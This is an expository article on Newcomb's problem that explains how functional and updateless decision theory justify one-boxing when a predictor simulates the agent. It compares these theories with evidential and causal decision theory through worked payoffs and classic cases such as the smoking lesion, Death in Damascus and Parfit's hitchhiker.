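# One choice for a brain and its simulations: functional and updateless decision theory in Newcomb's problem

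## What changes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs a simulation?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. A predictor has already either put money in one of them or left it empty, depending on what the predictor expected the agent to choose. Two principles of rational choice that agree about most ordinary decisions imply opposite choices here, and philosophers have debated the problem ever since.

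Much of that argument leaves the predictor's accuracy unexplained, but defenders of two newer theories care where it comes from. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose the output of her decision function that has the best results, counting its effects everywhere the function is computed. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she should choose the policy that looks best from her prior beliefs and then follow it, where a policy is a rule assigning an act to every observation she might make. Both theories recommend taking one box. The version of the problem that suits them best is one in which the predictor simulates the agent, so that the same reasoning occurs first in the predictor's machine and later in the agent's brain.

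### The boxes and two ways of valuing a choice

In the version of Newcomb's problem in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the paper that sets out FDT, a transparent box A holds $1,000 and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor, who has been right 99% of the time, put the million in box B if and only if she predicted one-boxing, and has since left. The agent knows all this and, we will assume, cares only about the money.

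| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. The agent weighs each outcome by its probability on the supposition that she does the act:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

Here a is an act, s is a state of the world (box B full, or box B empty), u(a, s) is the worth of the outcome, and P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the act. With a 99% predictor and worth measured in dollars:

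- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first sum when they work through EDT, but they give it correctly for FDT. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) has both figures right.) But if an agent is already certain that she will two-box, she gives one-boxing a probability of zero, and the formula is undefined for that choice.

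Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Its defenders have written it down in several ways. A simple one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits to the philosopher David Lewis, is

U(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

where the states must settle everything relevant that lies outside the agent's influence. The plain P(s) has replaced P(s | a), so the probability of a full box is the same number for both acts. Call it p:

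- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever p is, and CDT recommends it.

The two theories disagree even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. If she is right with probability q whichever act the agent chooses, EDT favours one-boxing when q × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is when q is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, concluded that a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to make the theories disagree.

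### The dominance argument

The case for two-boxing is that the predictor has already gone, so the money is either in box B or not. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the money is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it is better in every state. This argument does not depend on any particular decision theory's formula.

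Several additions to the story make the argument for taking both boxes harder to dismiss. Nozick, in a commentary that Gardner published in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), imagined that the far side of box B is transparent and that somebody has been looking into it for a week. This onlooker does not seem to change what the agent ought to do, and can see that the contents are already fixed. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the agent a friend who knows what is in the box and will signal which option is better for her. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent knows what a fully informed well-wisher would advise without needing the signal or even the friend.

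Dominance reasoning can go wrong, though. Schwarz describes a student who argues that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that she should not study because she will have more fun either way if she doesn't. Her argument fails because passing depends on studying. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts, and EDT and CDT differ over which kind of independence is needed. Newcomb's problem has the causal independence that CDT requires but lacks the probabilistic independence that EDT requires, since a full box is far more likely given one-boxing.

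Nozick used a case about heredity to argue that probabilistic dependence is not enough to defeat dominance. A man does not know which of two men is his father, only one of whom carried a gene that kills people in their middle thirties and also produces a scholarly bent. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing scholarship would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because nothing the man does now can alter who his father was. But he cautioned that a clear case like this does not settle an unclear one like Newcomb's problem unless somebody can explain why the unclear one is less clear. Defenders of FDT agree that one should ignore a mere gene or lesion, but hold that a predictor is different because she has a model of the agent's reasoning.

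One-boxers defend their choice by pointing out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers accept this and expect to leave with a thousand themselves. They say one-boxers are rich because they had better boxes in front of them. In the same way, business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but their tickets didn't make them rich.

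Nozick reported in 1969 that the people he asked divided almost evenly, with many on each side finding the other silly. Later counts vary with the audience. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* after Gardner described the problem in 1973, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. More professional philosophers favoured two boxes than one in a 2020 survey reported by Bourget and Chalmers (2023) in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. Of the 1,071 who took a position, 39.0% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.2% toward one, and 30.8% gave some other answer (respondents could endorse more than one), according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The 48 decision theorists were much less divided, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a tabulation of the same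 data.

### How the predictor might do it

The standard story doesn't specify how the predictor makes her forecast, and nothing so far depends on it. Nozick suggested that the predictor could be a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brain states to check a theory of human psychology, or could equally be God. Schwarz has a demon scan the agent's brain the night before. Gallow, in a review of *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, moves the scan back several years. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the predictor builds some representation of the agent, which could be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation.

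A predictor could also work from much less than a simulation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the predictor goes by nationality. Another predictor might be right equally often by copying the agent's reasoning into a computer, giving the copy a description of the two boxes, and observing what it decides.

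EDT and CDT treat the two predictors alike, because running a simulation doesn't change the payoffs, the probabilities or the causal order. EDT uses the probability that the box is full given each act, which is the same for both predictors. CDT uses the probability that the box is full, which the agent cannot now influence, whether the predictor consulted a passport or ran a program. This assumes that the agent is sure she is the person in front of the real boxes and not the copy.

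A simulation changes why the forecast and the choice agree. The nationality predictor gets an English agent wrong if she talks herself into one-boxing, because she is still English. A faithful simulation cannot make this mistake, because the copy went through the same reasoning yesterday as the agent does today, and reached the same result. Any last-minute argument that persuades the agent to switch to two boxes also persuaded the copy.

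### The twin in the other room

Philosophers had a similar case, the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, well before anyone proposed FDT. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the twin case, the other player is the agent's exact psychological twin, who weighs the same considerations in the same way, and both players know this.

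The payoffs are the same as in the table above, with "twin cooperates" replacing the full box and "twin defects" replacing the empty one. CDT recommends defecting, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. EDT recommends cooperating, because an agent who learns that they cooperated also learns that their twin did.

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. He redescribed the dilemma so that each prisoner may take a visible thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. As in Newcomb's problem, each prisoner can be sure of the thousand, and nothing he does now affects whether he also gets the million. The only difference is that the million depends on a prediction in Newcomb's problem and on the other prisoner's choice in the dilemma.

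Lewis removed the difference by arguing that the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice does not cause it. Nobody has to believe the prediction either, since a machine could release the million whenever some process gives a result that would have justified predicting one-boxing. Lewis thought the best example of such a process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament and watching what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner, so that prisoner's choice is a predictive process of the kind Newcomb's problem requires. Most partners are poor replicas, but a poor one may be good enough because the reliability threshold is only 0.5005. José Luis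 Bermúdez has since disputed that the two problems are the same, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis against him.

Lewis was a two-boxer. He held that one should take the thousand however reliable the predictor is, and defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma however alike the two prisoners are, even if they are certain to decide alike. He held this view even though he had considered prediction by simulation, so a simulation-based argument for one-boxing needs more than the fact that the copy will make the same choice.

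### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky and Soares use arithmetic to illustrate how two outputs can be linked without either causing the other. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both display 7336. A person who sees one display can be confident about the other, even though neither machine influences the other and their circuits may differ. A stray cosmic ray could spoil one of the answers, so the inference is not certain, but it is much better than a guess based on coincidence. By contrast, if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

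Here, a *computation* is an abstract procedure that leads from inputs to outputs, such as addition. An *implementation* is a physical process that carries out the procedure, such as the currents in a particular calculator as it adds two numbers. One computation can have many implementations, in quite different materials.

The relation resembles the distinction between a type and its tokens, which the philosopher C. S. Peirce drew in 1906. In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman explains it with a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four words if one counts tokens, the individual inscriptions, and two if one counts types, "remember" and "homework". Both counts are correct. Similarly, the two calculators perform two additions if one counts events, and one if one counts sums.

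The agent's choice can be counted in the same two ways. Yesterday a process in the predictor's computer ended in "one box" or "two boxes", and today a process in the agent's brain will end in one or the other. Counted as tokens, these are two events, and the agent is present only at today's. Counted as a type, they are a single computation with a single output for the input "two boxes, a predictor, a thousand dollars in plain view". Under CDT, the agent decides only the token, so yesterday's result is another fact about the past. Under FDT, yesterday's result is part of what she is deciding, because she decides the output of the type. This leaves the question of whether a brain and its simulation make one choice or two choices that are bound to match.

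## How does functional decision theory make one choice cover brain and simulation?

According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent decides the output of a computation everywhere that computation runs. This idea developed from an older argument about cooperation between people who reason alike.

### From superrationality to FDT

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent twenty friends a prisoner's dilemma. Each friend would make one choice, to be used against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Universal cooperation would earn everyone $57 and universal defection $19, but each player would earn more by defecting, whatever the others did.

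Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued for cooperating. If reasoning alone determines the answer, everyone will reach the same one, just as two students working separately both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So either all twenty players cooperate and get $57 each, or all twenty defect and get $19 each, and cooperating is better. He called people superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

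He thought the argument held even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes. A pupil who finds a mistake in her division and changes her answer from 49 to 39 revises her belief about what her classmates' envelopes contained all along, without supposing that her correction changed their contents.

Fourteen of the friends defected and received $43 each, and the six cooperators received $15 each. One defector, Scott Buresh, had assumed that everyone thought as he did. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, estimated that six or seven people would cooperate, and calculated that defecting would pay him about three times as much. Hofstadter objected that Buresh used his own mind to predict the others, then treated his final decision as independent of theirs. But the split vote also counts against Hofstadter's premise that his friends would all reason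 their way to the same answer. Any of the six cooperators would have received $39 by defecting if the other nineteen answers had stayed the same. When a predictor runs a faithful copy of the agent, the copy and the agent make the same choice, which Hofstadter could only assume of his friends.

Hofstadter admitted that "choice" was an awkward word for working out what logic requires. In *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2006) argued that genuine choices can occur in a mechanical and even deterministic universe, and applied his account to Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. He defended cooperating in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, arguing that one player's act can entail the other's without causing it. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he described people as machines that make choices and are still subject to determinism.

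The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a procedure. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an online summary, he advised choosing as though one controlled the output of the abstract computation. His longer *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) describes two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, set to the same calculation. Someone who knows the physical state of both machines but has not done the calculation cannot say what either will display, yet she is sure that they will agree. An ordinary causal graph cannot represent this remaining correlation, because knowing how each machine starts out should make the two results independent. Yudkowsky therefore added a variable for the unknown answer, with an arrow to each display. The variable represents the reasoner's uncertainty about the calculation's answer, and he did not mean it as a claim that abstract objects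 exist. A person and a simulation of her are like the two calculators, and the extra variable is the output of the computation they share.

Functional decision theory replaced timeless decision theory in 2017. Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020) with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action".

### Subjunctive dependence

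Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each *subjunctively depends* on that function. Under this definition, the brain and the simulation both depend on the function, not on each other, as two calculators' displays depend on the sum of 6288 and 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what sort of thing a function is.

Functional decision theory treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. The display causes what she writes, and she would have written something else if it had been different, so her writing depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. The calculators on opposite sides of the globe have no such causal link. One might trace their agreement to a common cause, such as the history of calculator-making on Earth.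 But if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, at opposite ends of the universe, their calculators would still agree.

A mere correlation, such as two calculators both happening to be pink, is not enough for one choice to cover both. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed agent who follows FDT will take both boxes, because her eye colour doesn't depend on her decision.

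However, the predictor does not have to run a copy of the agent. In another of Levinstein and Soares's cases, Death finds his victims using an appointment book that reliably lists where each person will be. They argue that if the book lists the agent in Damascus, it does so because her decision procedure leads her to stay there, so the entry depends on her procedure even if Death knows nothing about her reasoning. FDT therefore requires a forecast to be accurate because of what the agent's function outputs, and a simulation is the clearest example.

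### The equation and the steps

To compare CDT and FDT precisely, Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent's model of the world consists of a set of probabilities, P, and a graph, G, in which each node stands for a variable and arrows run from each variable to those it influences. The operation do(X = v) sets the variable X to the value v, ignoring whatever would normally have determined X, and then updates only the variables that can be reached by following the arrows from X.

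For an agent who has observed x, CDT is then

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

V is the value of the outcome, E is its expected value, and argmaxₐ picks out the act a that makes the expected value greatest. "Act" is what the agent's body does, and "Obs" is what she observes. FDT is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(F = a))

where F is the node that stands for the output of FDT when it runs on the inputs P, G and x. (Yudkowsky and Soares write the node's full name, underlining the inputs.) The graph now has to include arrows for subjunctive dependence as well as for causation. The observation has no separate term because it is one of the inputs that identify F, so an agent who sees something else intervenes on another node. That matters if the boxes are transparent, but in the standard problem she learns nothing about box B before choosing.

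Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. In Newcomb's problem she proceeds as follows.

1. She draws the graph. One arrow runs from F to her act and another from F to the prediction. The prediction leads to the contents of box B, and her act and the contents together determine the payoff. A separate variable for the predictor's accuracy makes the prediction match F 99% of the time.
2. She sets F to "one-box" and follows the arrows. Her body takes one box, and box B is full with probability 0.99. The expected value is $990,000.
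3. She sets F to "two-box" and follows the arrows again. Her body takes both boxes, and box B is full with probability 0.01. The expected value is $11,000.
4. She picks the larger figure, so the function outputs "one-box" and she takes one box.

Carl, the CDT agent, sets a node lower in the graph, the one for his physical act. That node has no arrow to the prediction, so box B is equally likely to be full in both of his hypotheticals, and two-boxing wins by $1,000. Fiona's figures match those of EDT, but she sets F instead of conditioning on her act, so she can evaluate both options whatever she expects to do. An EDT agent who is certain that she will two-box cannot condition on one-boxing. Agents following any of the three theories choose the same act when that act is correlated only with things it causes, as in most ordinary decisions.

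Fiona can use the FDT equation without circularity, even though she consults a model that contains a node for the output of the very function she is computing. She needs only a name for that output, and she can name it before she knows what it is, just as "the sum of 6288 and 1048" names a number for someone who hasn't yet added them up. The model can also describe its own contents without containing an endless series of nested copies. To show this, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, proved in 1938, which shows how to build a finite structure that contains an accurate representation of itself. Programmers use the same technique, called quining, to write programs that print their own source code. Such a program stores instructions for reconstructing its text and applies those instructions to themselves.

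### Why Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind

Fiona can follow this reasoning too, so she is nearly certain she will one-box and about 99% sure that box B is full. This may seem to give her a reason to take the other box as well.

Fiona rejects two-boxing even though she is 99% confident that the box is full. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to set F, the output of her decision function, to "two-box", and in that hypothetical the chance of a full box is 1%. Her 99% confidence is about the actual world, where the function outputs "one-box", so she has no reason to carry it over into a hypothetical where the output is different. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false, in which case we should also expect elliptic curves to have different properties. They describe hypotheticals as tools for comparing options, like notes on scratch paper, and Fiona uses the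 two-boxing hypothetical this way without believing it.

Like Hofstadter's pupil, Fiona thinks that the contents of the box have not changed since the predictor left, and that if her reasoning came out differently, the earlier run of that reasoning would have too. She does not think her decision sends a signal into the past.

If a cosmic ray struck her brain at the last moment and made her hand take both boxes, she would probably do better, leaving with $1,001,000. FDT is consistent with this. But she cannot arrange the accident by deliberating, because any conclusion she reaches that way is an output of the function, and a faithful simulation has already reached it.

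### The smoking lesion

Critics often say that one-boxing repeats the mistake of not smoking in the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced in 1980. In this problem, smoking is correlated with a fatal lung cancer but does not cause it. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives them the cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. CDT recommends smoking, while EDT in its simple form recommends against it because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

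Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In both problems, something outside her control determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a guaranteed thousand.

Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to show that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem. A CDT agent will accept a binding commitment to one-box if it is offered before the predictor makes a forecast. The same agent will refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, even before the cancer develops, because it would not improve the agent's chances of avoiding cancer. Causal theorists can explain this without FDT, since the first commitment would cause a favourable prediction and the second would not prevent cancer. Although the thought experiment shows that early commitments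 affect predictors and lesions differently, it does not show that an agent who made no commitment should one-box.

FDT distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the lesion problem by the arrows in its graph. An arrow runs from F to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but none runs from F to the cancer in the lesion problem, because the lesion causes cancer by a process that doesn't model anyone's reasoning.

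The lesion must still influence who smokes. Levinstein and Soares point out, in discussing a similar case, that this influence cannot act through F, because what a function outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact that no lesion can change. A lesion can only change which function the agent runs or whether her body carries out its output. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it changes which function she runs. In their model, an agent with the lesion enjoys smoking, and one without it values smoking at −$1. These different desires give the agents different decision functions, and Fiona cannot tell which is hers.

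Suppose that she is in fact running the function of someone who enjoys smoking. Let p be her probability of having the lesion, and q her probability that the other function would also output "smoke". Her two hypotheticals are worth

- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the expected value of a 1% chance of the million, and the $990,000 is that of a 99% chance. If she lacks the lesion, changing her function's output makes no difference, because the other function is in control. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000, so she smokes.

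The theories compare as follows, if the EDT agent treats smoking as decisive evidence of the lesion.

| | Chance of the million in Newcomb's problem | Chance of the million in the lesion problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 99% if she one-boxes, 1% if she two-boxes | 99% if she refrains, 1% if she smokes |
| CDT | The same for both acts | The same for both acts |
| FDT | 99% if she one-boxes, 1% if she two-boxes | The same for both acts |

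Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to this success. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused", include it for its historical importance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. The problem oddly requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires. If she could feel the craving, she would already have her evidence about the lesion, and smoking would add nothing to it. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of EDT. The problem also gives the EDT agent false beliefs. If everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation between smoking and the lesion would disappear.

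They prefer a case called XOR blackmail, where the agent knows her own desires. She has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to ask her for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she will not. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. Fiona refuses. Her output affects when she would receive such a letter but not whether the house has termites, so being willing to pay would only cost her $1,000 whenever the house was sound. A CDT agent also refuses, so the case distinguishes FDT from EDT but doesn't support one-boxing.

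### Dominance again

The dominance argument for two-boxing compares one-boxing and two-boxing while holding the contents of box B fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this imagines the agent's act changing while the output of her decision function stays the same. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator, given 6288 + 1048, displays 3159 while the sum is still 7336.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that FDT has its own dominance principle. If we hold fixed that the prediction nearly always matches the agent's output, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. EDT can also have a dominance principle, under which refusing to smoke "dominates" smoking. They conclude that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so appealing to dominance cannot decide between the theories.

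A causal theorist has a good reply to this. In the original argument, two-boxing is better in *every* state. One-boxing has no such advantage under FDT when the predictor is 99% accurate, because in the 1% of cases where the prediction doesn't match the agent's output, a two-boxer gets $1,001,000 and a one-boxer gets nothing. One-boxing is better only on average, which is a weaker claim than dominance in the ordinary sense. This reply fails if the predictor is perfect.

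The causal theorist can also argue that imagining two-boxing with the box still full is no stranger than other hypotheticals. When we ask what would have happened if someone had struck a match, we normally imagine a small change just before the match was struck and leave the earlier past alone. Similarly, a working calculator would display 3159 if a cosmic ray hit it at the right moment, and arithmetic would stay the same. FDT's defenders can reply that such an accident is not one of a deliberating agent's options, but this assumes that her options are outputs of a function, which the causal theorist denies.

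Levinstein and Soares try to resolve the deadlock with a case in which following causal dominance seems to lead to a bad choice. Death, who predicts perfectly, has told a traveller that he is coming for her tomorrow, and she will escape only if she is somewhere he did not predict. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping is worth $1,000 to her, and dying on Olympus would get her a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

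| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is waiting, both cities are better for the agent than Olympus, so CDT rules out climbing it. But she knows she will meet Death wherever she goes, which makes Olympus worth $500 and the cities nothing, so under FDT she should climb.

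A committed causal theorist can insist that a traveller who dies on Olympus would have lived if she had stayed in Damascus. This claim is consistent with two-boxing against a perfect predictor, but it is harder to accept here because the traveller knows in advance that neither city will save her. The case is better evidence against causal dominance than for FDT, since EDT also recommends the climb.

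### Where the arrows come from

The result of Fiona's calculation depends on the arrow from F to the prediction, but FDT has no rule for when to draw it. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an operation that would suppose a logical sentence to be true and work out what else would follow. They do not know how to define this operation, partly because at least one of Fiona's suppositions about F must be mathematically impossible. So they require that the graph "be given as an input to FDT", just as CDT takes a causal graph.

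CDT has an advantage here, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for functional decision theory, and they are not sure that Pearl's framework can solve it.

Levinstein and Soares suggest that an agent can infer some of the dependence from her conditional probabilities. But these cannot be enough by themselves, because the EDT agent's probabilities in Newcomb's problem and the lesion problem are the same except for the names of the variables. Fiona draws different graphs for the two problems because she also believes that the predictor's forecast reflects her reasoning and the cancer does not. If someone persuaded her to remove the arrow from F to the prediction, she would apply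 the same equation and take both boxes. A two-boxer could therefore accept the equation and dispute only the arrow.

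## What does it add to choose a policy before looking at the evidence?

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the same closed box whatever the predictor expected, so she has only one situation to plan for. If box B is transparent, she could see it either full or empty, and which she sees depends partly on how the predictor expected her to respond. An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) uses her prior beliefs to choose her response to each case, even if she has already looked.

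### Worlds as programs that run the agent

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the theory in an online post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code, S, and receives an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has to return an output, Y, and the reader is to consider what would follow if S returned Y on this input rather than something else.

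The most direct consequence of choosing Y is that every program that runs S on X as a subroutine would receive Y. The choice also has consequences in any program that contains a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S. Dai treats the physical universe as one of these programs. The agent doesn't know which program her universe is, so she keeps a list of candidates and assigns a value to each way they might run. She also can't work out everything that follows from a given output, so Dai assumes that she has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities, but leaves open how to build one.

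Newcomb's problem with a faithful simulation makes a short program of this kind:

1. Run S on the input "two boxes, one of them closed", and record the result as the prediction.
2. Put $1,000,000 in box B if the prediction is "one-box".
3. Run S on the same input again, and have the agent's body carry out the result.
4. Pay out whatever the body takes.

The agent searches this program for places where it runs S on her current input, and finds two. The program pays $1,000,000 if S returns "one-box" and $1,000 if S returns "two-box". She can compare these payoffs without knowing which of the two runs she is.

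An updateless agent still responds to evidence, and in most situations she behaves just like an agent who updates. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. An algorithm is given the colors of the balls drawn so far and reports a probability that the next one is red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. Before the first draw the best report is 1/2, and after one red ball it is 4/9. A Bayesian reaches 4/9 by discarding the possibilities in which the first ball was white. Dai's algorithm instead chooses the report for the input "one red ball" that gives the best average score over every order in which the balls might come out. Orders that begin with white never produce that input, so they don't affect which report is best. The two methods can give different answers only when an agent's response to one observation affects what happens in histories where she observes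 something else.

### Two copies with different labels

In Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1, the agent looks for the best output for the input she has received. In 2010 Dai found a case that this version seems unable to handle. Someone copies the agent, labels the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its label. Each must choose A or B without communicating with the other. They get $10 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

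Copy 1 cannot tell whether A is a good choice without knowing what S returns for label 2, and copy 2 likewise needs to know what S returns for label 1. Copy 2 can also use any argument that leads copy 1 to A. If both break the tie alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing.

Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, has each copy choose a complete policy for both labels. Of the four possible policies, "A for both" and "B for both" earn nothing, while the two that assign a different choice to each label earn $20 in total. The copies must still break a tie, but both now face the same tie between the same two policies. Breaking it alphabetically, they both choose "A if labelled 1, B if labelled 2", and each carries out its own part.

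A designer could make UDT 1 succeed here by giving it a mathematical intuition under which copy 1 expects B from copy 2 and copy 2 expects A from copy 1, but then the designer would have solved the problem for the agent. UDT 1 can also fail without a tie. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers her $10 or $20. A simulation determines what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and she gets nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT 1 agent who expects her counterpart to take $10 will take $10 as well. A UDT 1.1 agent compares policies, finds that "$20 either way" is best, and takes $20.

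McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions formally. The value of a policy f under UDT 1.1 is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E is a possible history of all the programs on the agent's list, U(E) is how much she values that history, and M(f, E) is the probability her mathematical intuition gives to E if she implements f. She finds the policy f* with the highest value without using her observation, and uses the input X only to look up her output, f*(X).

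### When the agent can see into the box

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem, which they credit to Drescher, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B after seeing that it was full. We again assume she is right 99% of the time. The agent has four policies to choose from.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
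|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

A UDT agent adopts the policy in the top row. If she then sees a full box, she takes the million and leaves a thousand dollars she could also have taken.

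CDT and EDT agents take both boxes even when they see that box B is full. They first update on what they see, and then compare $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking only box B. CDT also recommends taking both boxes when box B is closed, but EDT recommends taking only box B in that case, because doing so is evidence that the box is full. Once the agent can see the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them. The predictor can foresee this, so CDT and EDT agents usually find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

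Fiona, the FDT agent, takes one box. Her graph has one node for her function's output on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty one. When she sees a full box and considers two-boxing, she sets the "full" node to "two-box" and follows the arrows to the prediction, then to the contents of the box, and then to what she sees. In this hypothetical she is probably looking at an empty box, so the "empty" node determines what she does. What she sees in each hypothetical depends on which action she is considering, just as the contents of the closed box did.

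Fiona believes her eyes when she sees that the box is full, but she doesn't treat that fact as fixed when she compares her options, because whether she sees a full box depends on how she responds to seeing one. A two-boxer will answer that she has already seen one, and that the histories in which she sees an empty box no longer matter.

### The hitchhiker and the argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares try to make one-boxing more acceptable by comparing it to Parfit's hitchhiker. In this case, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her life at $1,000,000.

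Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents would have nothing to gain by paying. They know this in advance, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. An FDT or UDT agent would pay, so it gets the ride. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with the rescue in place of the million and the fare in place of the thousand.

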